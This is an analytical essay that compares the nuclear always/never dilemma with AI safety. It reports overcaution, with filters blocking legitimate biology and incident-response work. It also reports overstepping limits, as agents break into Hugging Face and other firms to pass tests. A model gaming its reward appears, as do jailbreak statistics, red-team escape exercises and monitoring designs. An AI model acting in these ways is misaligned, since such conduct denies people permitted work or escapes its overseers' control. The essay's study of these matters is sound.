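The 3/*n* rule of thumb is a shortcut for an exact equation. If every accident has the same chance *p* of producing a yield, independently of the others, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* accidents without a yield falls to 5 per cent:

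(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 32 accidents, *p* is about 0.09. If the risk had been 9 per cent per accident, the United States would still have had about one chance in 20 of getting through all 32 without a nuclear yield. The Pentagon's list averages about one accident a year, so it would take about three million years to accumulate the three million accidents needed to confirm the one-in-a-million limit.

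Half of the listed accidents are weak evidence even on this point, because they involved no complete weapon. The official summaries that the Center for Defense Information reprints describe 12 accidents in which a weapon and its core were not together. In four more, the core was aboard the aircraft but the crew had not inserted it. That leaves 16 accidents, including one whose details are classified, which the Center thinks was the loss of the attack submarine *Scorpion* in 1968. With 16 accidents, the upper bound rises to about 17 per cent.

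Counting weapons instead of accidents hardly helps, because weapons in the same accident are not separate trials. The 15 accidents with published details involved at least 29 weapons, which would give a bound of about 10 per cent if each weapon were a separate trial, but the four bombs at Thule, for example, all went through the same crash.

The 16 accidents also tested different safeguards. The chemical explosive clearly detonated in only three, at Palomares, at Thule and in the November 1958 crash of a B-47 at Dyess Air Force Base, Texas. Even if each of these had a 50% chance of producing a nuclear yield, there was a one in eight chance that none would. The real risk was probably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from nuclear tests and calculations. Goldsboro tested the firing system, but one accident is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

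The accident record rules out the most pessimistic estimates. If one in four accidents with a complete weapon produced a nuclear yield, the chance of having 16 such accidents without one would be only about 1 per cent.

The total of 32 depends on what officials decided to count. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) reports that the Pentagon listed 17 accidents in 1968, 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980. The Pentagon left out four accidents with Thor missile launches at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. It also left out the Grand Forks fire of September 1980, although it included the Titan II explosion four days later. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 weapons had been in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

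A longer list of incidents makes the services look more accident-prone but the weapons look safer, since none of the incidents produced a nuclear yield. If all 1,200 weapons counted as independent trials, the upper bound on the probability of a yield would fall to about 0.25 per cent. That is still about 2,500 times the official limit, and many of the incidents may have been too minor to test a weapon's safety.

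Thirty of the 32 accidents happened in the 18 years up to the Thule crash, about 1.7 a year. The list has only two more in the rest of 1968 and the following 12 years. Nukestrat's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents* reports no known accidents after 1980, but this is weaker evidence because the Pentagon had not updated its list when Maggelet and Oskins wrote in 2014.

The services may have become more careful, but they also flew armed aircraft much less. According to the Pentagon's summary, most of the aircraft accidents happened on transport missions or airborne alert. At least seven of the 16 accidents with complete weapons involved weapons on alert or in alert exercises. In June 1960, for example, a BOMARC air defence missile in New Jersey, kept ready to launch within two minutes, burned after a helium tank exploded. The fire destroyed the warhead without detonating its chemical explosive.

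This pattern supports parts of each theory. Perrow and Sagan were right that a force kept ready would go on having accidents, but the rate fell by about 90% once the government changed what the force did. Leveson and colleagues think that removing a hazard is usually cheaper and more effective than adding protection against it. Ending airborne alert is an example, since no amount of crew training could have made refuelling an armed bomber as safe as leaving it on the ground.

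### How much of the conflict was a choice?

Engineers wanted to refit older weapons to make accidents less dangerous, and the House Armed Services Committee panel called one such refit, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), "relatively simple and inexpensive". The panel saw "no technical reasons" to delay putting ENDS in every weapon, or insensitive high explosive and fire-resistant pits in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft. If the panel was right, the long delay in fitting ENDS had little to do with any conflict with readiness.

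Mello disputed that the panel's whole programme would be cheap. He estimated that carrying it out across the 1990 stockpile would have required dozens of nuclear tests, tens of billions of dollars and a new manufacturing complex. But most of this would have been needed to change the explosives and pits, so his objection hardly applies to refitting older bombs with ENDS.

The engineers' answer also covers less than Sagan's argument. ENDS protects a weapon in a fire or crash, but it is designed to let a proper launch order through. It cannot help a president who has ten minutes to decide whether a warning is real, or stop a commander from misusing authority given in advance. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit Perrow's theory better than most of the bomber accidents do. But officers found the errors in time, so high-reliability theorists can also cite these cases as support.

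### Forces that can afford to wait

Time pressure comes mainly from the fear of losing the weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 400 warheads in silos and that a surprise attack would leave only 40. A president who waits to see whether a warning is real may lose nine-tenths of the force. If the country also has 400 warheads on hidden submarines, the president can wait and still have 440. In the earlier example of a warning system with one genuine alarm in a hundred, waiting would prevent a mistaken launch in the other 99.

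Nuclear forces that can survive an attack ease the conflict in a way that better locks cannot, because they let a government meet "always" without acting quickly. That leaves time for checks that serve "never". The Pentagon cited missiles that could survive an attack as one reason for ending airborne alert, and Britain can keep its missiles at several days' notice to fire because its submarines are hidden.

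A submarine force also has to be large enough to survive an enemy that finds some of it. Suppose a treaty allows a country 960 warheads at sea, and each submarine carries 24 missiles. With eight warheads per missile, the warheads would fill five submarines. With four per missile, they would fill ten, and an enemy that found one submarine would destroy a tenth of the force instead of a fifth. The House Armed Services Committee panel expected lower treaty limits to push the Navy towards lighter loads for this reason.

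Submarines do not remove the conflict, however, because they are hard to reach by radio. The panel noted in 1990 that a crew could enable a launch without outside information, and asked for a review of whether this should continue. The coded device that the Navy reportedly added later makes an unauthorised launch harder, but the crew may be unable to fire if the code never arrives. A submarine crew can wait hours or days for a message, while a silo crew under attack has minutes.

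Having such a force does not oblige a government to use the extra time. The United States still keeps its Minuteman missiles on alert.

### Performance, money and pride

During the Cold War, some safety measures would have made a weapon or force less capable in war, while others would mainly have taken money or time, or caused embarrassment.

| Safety measure | What it cost, or would have cost |
|---|---|
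| Insensitive explosive in the W88 | **Performance:** range, yield or one warhead per missile |
| Insensitive explosive in artillery shells | **Performance:** the shell would not fit the gun |
| Outside codes for Minuteman crews | **Performance:** a crew cut off from headquarters cannot fire |
| Ending airborne alert in 1961 | **Performance:** bombers that could survive a surprise attack |
| Ending airborne alert in 1968 | Little, since missiles had taken over most of the task |
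| ENDS in older bombs | Money and factory time, with a small loss of reliability |
| Attaching Trident warheads after loading the missile | Extra work at the base |
| Setting the F-4 switch just before take-off | A last-minute step, which Sandia's representative thought crews had time for |

Transport is another area where safety could have been improved with little loss of readiness. In 1990 nuclear weapons travelled more than a million miles a year, on over 1,000 vehicle trips. The Energy Department flew only warheads with insensitive explosive. The Defense Department, which also had to move weapons overseas, had no such rule, and the House Armed Services Committee panel wanted one policy for both. Keeping the other warheads off aircraft would have made some deliveries slower and more awkward, but it would not have weakened any weapon.

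Two Sandia executives opposed the 1974 refits partly out of pride, because the refits would suggest past mistakes. This reason had nothing to do with readiness.

Spending also reduced some of the performance losses from safety measures. The military could end airborne alert with little loss of readiness only after the government had paid for Polaris and Minuteman, and designers of the W87-1 can use insensitive explosive because the government is paying for a larger aeroshell on a new missile.

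Money does least to ease the conflict between readiness and safety when a force loses contact with its government. Better communications make this less likely, but a government still has to decide in advance whether its crews can fire if it happens.

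## Do AI developers face the same dilemma?

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face something like the always/never dilemma in their models, in the companies themselves and in the competition between them. The parallel is closer in some places than in others.

### Models, companies and rivals

A model should help with every legitimate request and never with a catastrophic one. It should also never act outside its authority, which matters more now that developers sell models as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. A model's refusal to give someone a recipe for nerve gas works roughly like a permissive action link (PAL) on a weapon. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to finish a harmless task is more like a crew that launches without an order.

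An AI company has to keep improving and releasing models because its customers and investors expect it to, but it must never release a dangerous model or lose control of one. It designs the product, judges its safety and puts it into use, so it combines the roles of the weapons laboratories and the armed services.

Companies also fear that waiting will hand the lead to a rival, much as SAC feared a first strike, but the threat to companies is much slower. SAC expected 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes the effect of holding back one model as a delay of "weeks or months" for users. A company that loses a month can still release a better model later, whereas SAC could not recover a bomber destroyed on the ground. Waiting would be more dangerous if a lead tended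 to grow, for instance because a better model speeds up work on the next one.

It is also hard to know who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Rivals will therefore probably judge the balance of power differently, and a company that is ahead may act as if it had no lead because it cannot measure it.

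*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can even increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Sandia's engineers hoped in 1961 that safer weapons would allow greater readiness, while Stafford and colleagues describe the same effect as a danger.

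### One harmful request in ten thousand

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also add a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks the conversation and blocks what it rates as harmful. Like a lock on a bomb, a classifier can wrongly block legitimate use or fail to stop dangerous use.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest.

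- It stops 99 harmful requests and misses one.
- It refuses 1 per cent of 999,900 legitimate requests, or about 10,000.

Fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests are harmful, even though the filter correctly classifies 99 per cent of both harmful and harmless requests. As with false missile warnings, this happens because the thing being detected is very rare.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. Annoying 10,000 users would be justified to block 99 requests for help with a biological weapon, but not to block 99 requests for pirated films.

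The example makes the filter look better than it is, because people who want something harmful can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Modern PALs limit repeated attempts by allowing only a few wrong codes. A developer can likewise suspend an account after several suspicious requests, but this will also lock out some honest users.

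### What the filters cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written list of rules. They mainly guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it was not statistically significant.

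Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper system that works in two stages:

1. A probe, a very simple detector that reads the model's internal activity while it writes an answer, checks every conversation at almost no cost.
2. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads both the request and the answer. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

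They ran the filter for a month, from 1 December 2025, on real traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. That would be about 500 of the million requests above, instead of 10,000. The figure includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones, so the rate of mistaken refusals cannot be higher. Anthropic says the filter adds about 1 per cent to the computing required.

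| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a better one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic advertises an 87 per cent drop in refusals, which comes from comparing 0.05 with the 0.38 from the earlier sample. Cunningham and colleagues found a fall of only about a third when they compared the new system with their own version of the older one. The final system also resisted attacks better than the one before it but refused slightly more, so the trade-off between the two errors is smaller but still exists.

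The probe helps partly because its mistakes differ from a classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's errors matched a classifier's less closely than two classifiers' errors matched each other. For the same reason, Sandia's engineers made the strong links in a warhead respond to different inputs.

These checks take little time. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a small filtering model would finish a check within a millisecond on a chip their start-up has designed but not yet built, and that a current chip takes about 38 times as long. An extra check can prevent a missile crew from launching in time, but few users would notice a delay of a fraction of a second.

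### Over-refusal in practice

Over-refusal, or refusing a legitimate request, is rare in ordinary use but common in a few subjects. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. But at first the safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology. In August Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent in its tests. The model still did not help with professional biology research or drug development.

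When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. This is a much milder failure than a dud warhead, since the user still gets some help.

*BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to screen biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 per cent of the toxins but only 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Strictly, every refusal was a failure, since the job was to screen the sequences, but Opus 4.8 was far better than Sonnet 5 at telling toxins from harmless sequences. The smaller Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing, and the only sequence it did not allow was harmless.

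Over-refusal can also do harm in an emergency. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Its staff wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish the company's investigators from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

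Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that leading American models are dangerous to rely on during an attack, because they may refuse to examine malicious code or may flag the defender's account. His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this view. Hugging Face's report was more careful. It said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

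### Does constant use teach developers more?

The United States has acknowledged 32 nuclear weapon accidents. AI developers see far more failures and can correct them faster, because people use their models constantly. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter within about two months of launching Fable 5, while the Pentagon took more than 16 years to ban loading the SRAM-A missile in peacetime.

But most of this feedback is about failures of "always". A biologist who can't get an answer complains the same day, while someone who has tricked a model into giving dangerous advice keeps quiet. Developers try to find failures of "never" by paying people to attack their filters. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers made about 198,000 attempts on their final system over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness.

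That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Attackers had found 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system, a rate that would give between three and four in 198,000. If attempts were independent, there would still have been about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none at that rate, so the new filter might be no better than the old one. The results also depend on who the attackers are. The paid attackers failed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many dangerous questions, in the system that first ran a classifier that needs little compute. Experts outside that programme did find some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

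### Can one improvement serve both demands?

A nuclear warhead that does not work is usually safe, as the W47 was when its safing device stuck, but a model that does not work properly can be both unhelpful and unsafe. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may leave the job undone and delete the wrong files, so teaching it to follow instructions better makes it more useful and safer.

Some newer models have improved on both measures. In its July 2026 safety report on Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model still responded safely to most harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The results for Sonnet 5, reported a month earlier, were mixed. In coding tests related to cyberattacks, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The older Opus 4.5 handled 99.78 per cent of prohibited requests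 correctly, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's figures. It refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

A more capable model is more useful, but it can also do more harm if someone misuses it, which makes "never" harder to meet. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with a biological weapon, so it blocked many biology requests. Fable 5's successor was better at cyberattacks, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and accepted that the filters would block some harmless work.

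Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn developers against treating a more reliable model as a safer system. In their example, a model used in American health care predicted patients' medical costs to choose who would get extra help. Black patients spent less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

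### Who sets the requirement?

The armed services specified what a warhead had to do, and Walske's letter set limits on the chance of an accident. An AI developer mostly sets both requirements for itself. Nobody ordered Anthropic to answer biology questions, so it could launch Fable 5 even though the model would not answer most of them, and accept the complaints. SAC, by contrast, could not have offered the president a bomber force that would not attack half its targets.

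This freedom makes the conflict less severe, since a developer can give up part of "always" whenever it thinks the risk is too high, but it also lets the developer give up part of "never". No outside authority appears to have set a figure like one in a million for how often a filter may miss a catastrophic request, and a company that loses customers to a less cautious rival will be tempted to loosen its own limit. Customers have some power too, as Hugging Face showed when it switched to a model without such filters.

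### What counts as a harmful request?

A crew can check whether an order to launch a nuclear weapon is genuine by comparing it against a code. A request to an AI model has no such code, and the same words can come from a doctor or a poisoner. Legitimate research can also involve dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against.

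The always/never rule assumes that everyone knows which uses are authorised, but two experts may label the same question about a virus differently. This weakens the parallel without making a developer's job easier, because a filter's error rates depend on how the test requests were labelled. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that it considers very probably harmless, as a margin for its own uncertainty.

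Developers can avoid part of the problem by checking the person instead of the request. Anthropic now has a programme that gives verified life scientists access to some of its models with looser biology filters. This is closer to a PAL, since it lets authorised people in without judging what they want to do. It also has the weakness that Sagan and Bunn described at nuclear sites, because a verified scientist might be dishonest or lose control of an account.

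### Before release

Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they see little of its development. The parallel with nuclear forces is strongest during that period, because the staff depend on the new model for their work and are under pressure to finish it, while the public has no way to ask awkward questions.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how little outsiders may learn about such incidents. When Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT, announced that it was working with Hugging Face on an incident that occurred during one of OpenAI's own model evaluations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes how OpenAI's models had broken in while looking for ways to pass their tests. The public first heard of the break-in from Hugging Face. If the models had damaged only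 OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI would have decided whether anyone else found out.

OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the wider review. The outside assessment was more scrutiny than the nuclear laboratories usually had from outsiders, but OpenAI chose the assessors.

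### The argument over nuclear comparisons

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety regulation. Some authors want an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction. They proposed that rival powers could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure.

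Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. A state cannot easily hide the reactors and centrifuges it needs for a bomb, but anyone can copy a published AI model. Companies released 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two. Nuclear power is fairly easy to distinguish from nuclear weapons, while the same AI model might help to design a medicine or a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero would rather have governments agree on responsible behaviour than try to restrict access to the technology.

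Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ greatly, since finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself informative. Her reply is persuasive for the always/never dilemma, because most of the critics' objections concern the spread of the technology between countries and companies rather than how one organisation handles two conflicting demands. Open release is an exception, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, whereas the United States could put locks on the bombs it had stationed with its allies.

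Klyman and Piliero find one nuclear idea worth copying. American officials shared PAL technology with the Soviet Union, and Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has called for a "permissive action link for AI" that a country would want its competitors to use too. Jeffrey Ding's historical study of such sharing, which Hatz also reviews, found that complex safety technology was hard to share without strong trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. It is also unclear what an AI link would check, since a PAL only has to recognise a code, while today's AI filters have to infer someone's purpose from a conversation.

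Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons from Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and other industrial disasters rather than from weapons. They reject speculation that AI itself could cause an apocalypse, which motivates many of the comparisons with weapons. They also argue that AI is not so new that older ideas about safety no longer apply. They worry about constant rush, cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news, and managers who treat safety paperwork as an end in itself. Stevens made similar complaints about the nuclear weapons programme.

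No published study appears to have applied Feaver's always/never dilemma to AI developers. In online discussions, some people concerned about AI risk have briefly compared a weapon's two kinds of reliability with the trade-off between usefulness and safety in systems for controlling AI.

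## What have AI developers done when capability and safety conflicted?

AI developers have sometimes chosen capability and sometimes safety. Until early 2026 the best-documented decisions favoured capability, and most of them weakened a promise the company had made. Since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped some of their training, usually for a few weeks.

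### Promises that gave way

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to study how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised share.

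Outsiders could not settle the dispute, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power each team used. The promise was for a fifth of the 2023 amount, which would be only 2 per cent of OpenAI's total by the end of the four years if its computing power grew tenfold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for its most dangerous models. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. The clause resembles the Defense Department's "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", except that the limit on safety depends partly on what the least careful competitor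 does.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. The new policy calls for a pause only if Anthropic has a significant lead. It also comes with a public roadmap of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, many of which Anthropic says will need large company-wide efforts.

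Anthropic describes a real problem, but a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If that does not count as a significant lead, the remaining promise would rarely apply.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI explained its summer pauses in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks in artificial settings called environments. RL follows pre-training, in which the model learns from very large amounts of text.

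| Date in 2026 | Developer | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | A model was learning to trick its reward system | Training of Mythos Preview, which restarted from an earlier version | Three days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic | Staff could not vet new environments fast enough | All changes to RL environments | About a month |
| April | Anthropic | Mythos had become a likely target for skilled attackers | Most new product features | Until teams met set criteria, mostly by early summer |
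| July to August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in | RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| July to August | OpenAI | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Its models had broken into three organisations | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
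| 20 September | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Its researchers raised safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of that model | No new date given |
| 30 November | Anthropic | No incident | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It now monitors its agents' work with software that uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work itself, so with a fixed number of chips it would get about a sixth less of that work done. Anthropic's filter for customer conversations adds only about 1 per cent to the computing used. OpenAI's monitoring needs more because it examines an agent's whole sequence of actions and uses models that need more computing to investigate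 anything suspicious.

No company appears to have paused because a rival had. Anthropic stopped some of its work in August because of its own incidents, and released an updated Fable model on 1 September. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Axios thought OpenAI's August delay of Astra might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

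OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far, meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Four weeks after publishing those results, OpenAI halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the new model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

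The September pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments during the pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and tightened network restrictions before it resumed training, but an 11-day search can't show that no others remain.

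Anthropic's delay in November is unusual because no accident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, while Mathur describes only a delay to training.

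Six weeks is a large part of a few months' lead over an American rival, but a smaller part of the lead over Chinese developers, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months. It is also short compared with the time he thinks safety research needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

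Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading in an IPO that raised $81 billion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. One rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because they may have thought six weeks was too short to matter.

### Locking part of a model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but restricted access to its most advanced cybersecurity functions. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical", meaning the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it through a programme called Daybreak Blue to people who defend computer systems.

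Of the decisions made in 2026, this restriction is the closest to a permissive action link, since it limits who may use a dangerous function and leaves the rest of the product available. Anthropic had already restricted a whole model, Mythos, to trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was adding another 150 organisations. Each new partner makes the model more useful for defence but adds a place from which access could leak, as when more headquarters hold the code for a weapon. Some of the partners' access has no such lock, because Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it was still writing security practices for those partners.

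For everyone else, Astra's safeguards depend partly on how reliably the model refuses misuse. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that succeeds in practice should be lower than the remaining 8.5 per cent, because OpenAI also uses classifiers, restricts accounts it considers high-risk and looks for signs of abuse afterwards.

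A PAL stops a person from using a weapon without authorization, but Astra might also exceed its authority without any malicious user. OpenAI therefore added monitors that can stop a task while it is running. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company runs Astra inside its own software, the task ends. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. For example, a check could stop Astra halfway through repairing a network, leaving the user without its help during an attack.

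### Quick changes and slow ones

Strategic Air Command stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped its models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. Both organisations could act fast because they controlled the activity and only had to stop it.

The developers have been slower to change their rules. On 18 August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, but on 1 September it was still judging Astra by the existing thresholds. None of its three posts mentions the clause about rivals. Anthropic had changed its main rule in February, before the summer's incidents, and its August post does not restore the promise to pause.

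Developers can also be slow to close older gaps in protection. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on some contractors' conversations until April 2026. The United States was similarly slow to fit ENDS to its older weapons. Anthropic's delay was far shorter, at 11 months, and contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers.

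In April, Anthropic departed from the nuclear pattern by acting on warning signs before any public accident. During the month-long freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for faults and returned them to use only after repairs. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic admits that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where its models broke into other organisations. It had relied mostly on a single layer of defence, the settings of the test environment.

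A public accident at one company can also expose hidden ones at another. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role at Hugging Face. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote to Anthropic that its earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Google disclosed in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The 1980 fire at Grand Forks had no such effect on older warheads, partly because the public did not know how dangerous it had been.

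### Who can overrule a developer?

The Drell panel of 1990 wanted reviewers from outside the development team, a way to take disputes to officials who could act, and a rule that someone had to show a weapon was safe. AI companies have recently accepted more outside scrutiny, and the panel's proposals help show how much that scrutiny could achieve.

Amodei's September essay called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Six people from METR now do this at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have offices, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may publicly object to a removal. Anthropic also bars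 evaluators from owning its shares or depending on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

These terms are better than those of the nuclear safety groups whose members depended on the armed services for promotion. But Anthropic chose METR and decides how much access other reviewers get. SecureBio, a non-profit that is checking the biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's permission to publish. Reuters also found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks.

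Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for the regulator, so a bank cannot choose them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. The six will probably spend much of their time just reading what the company produces.

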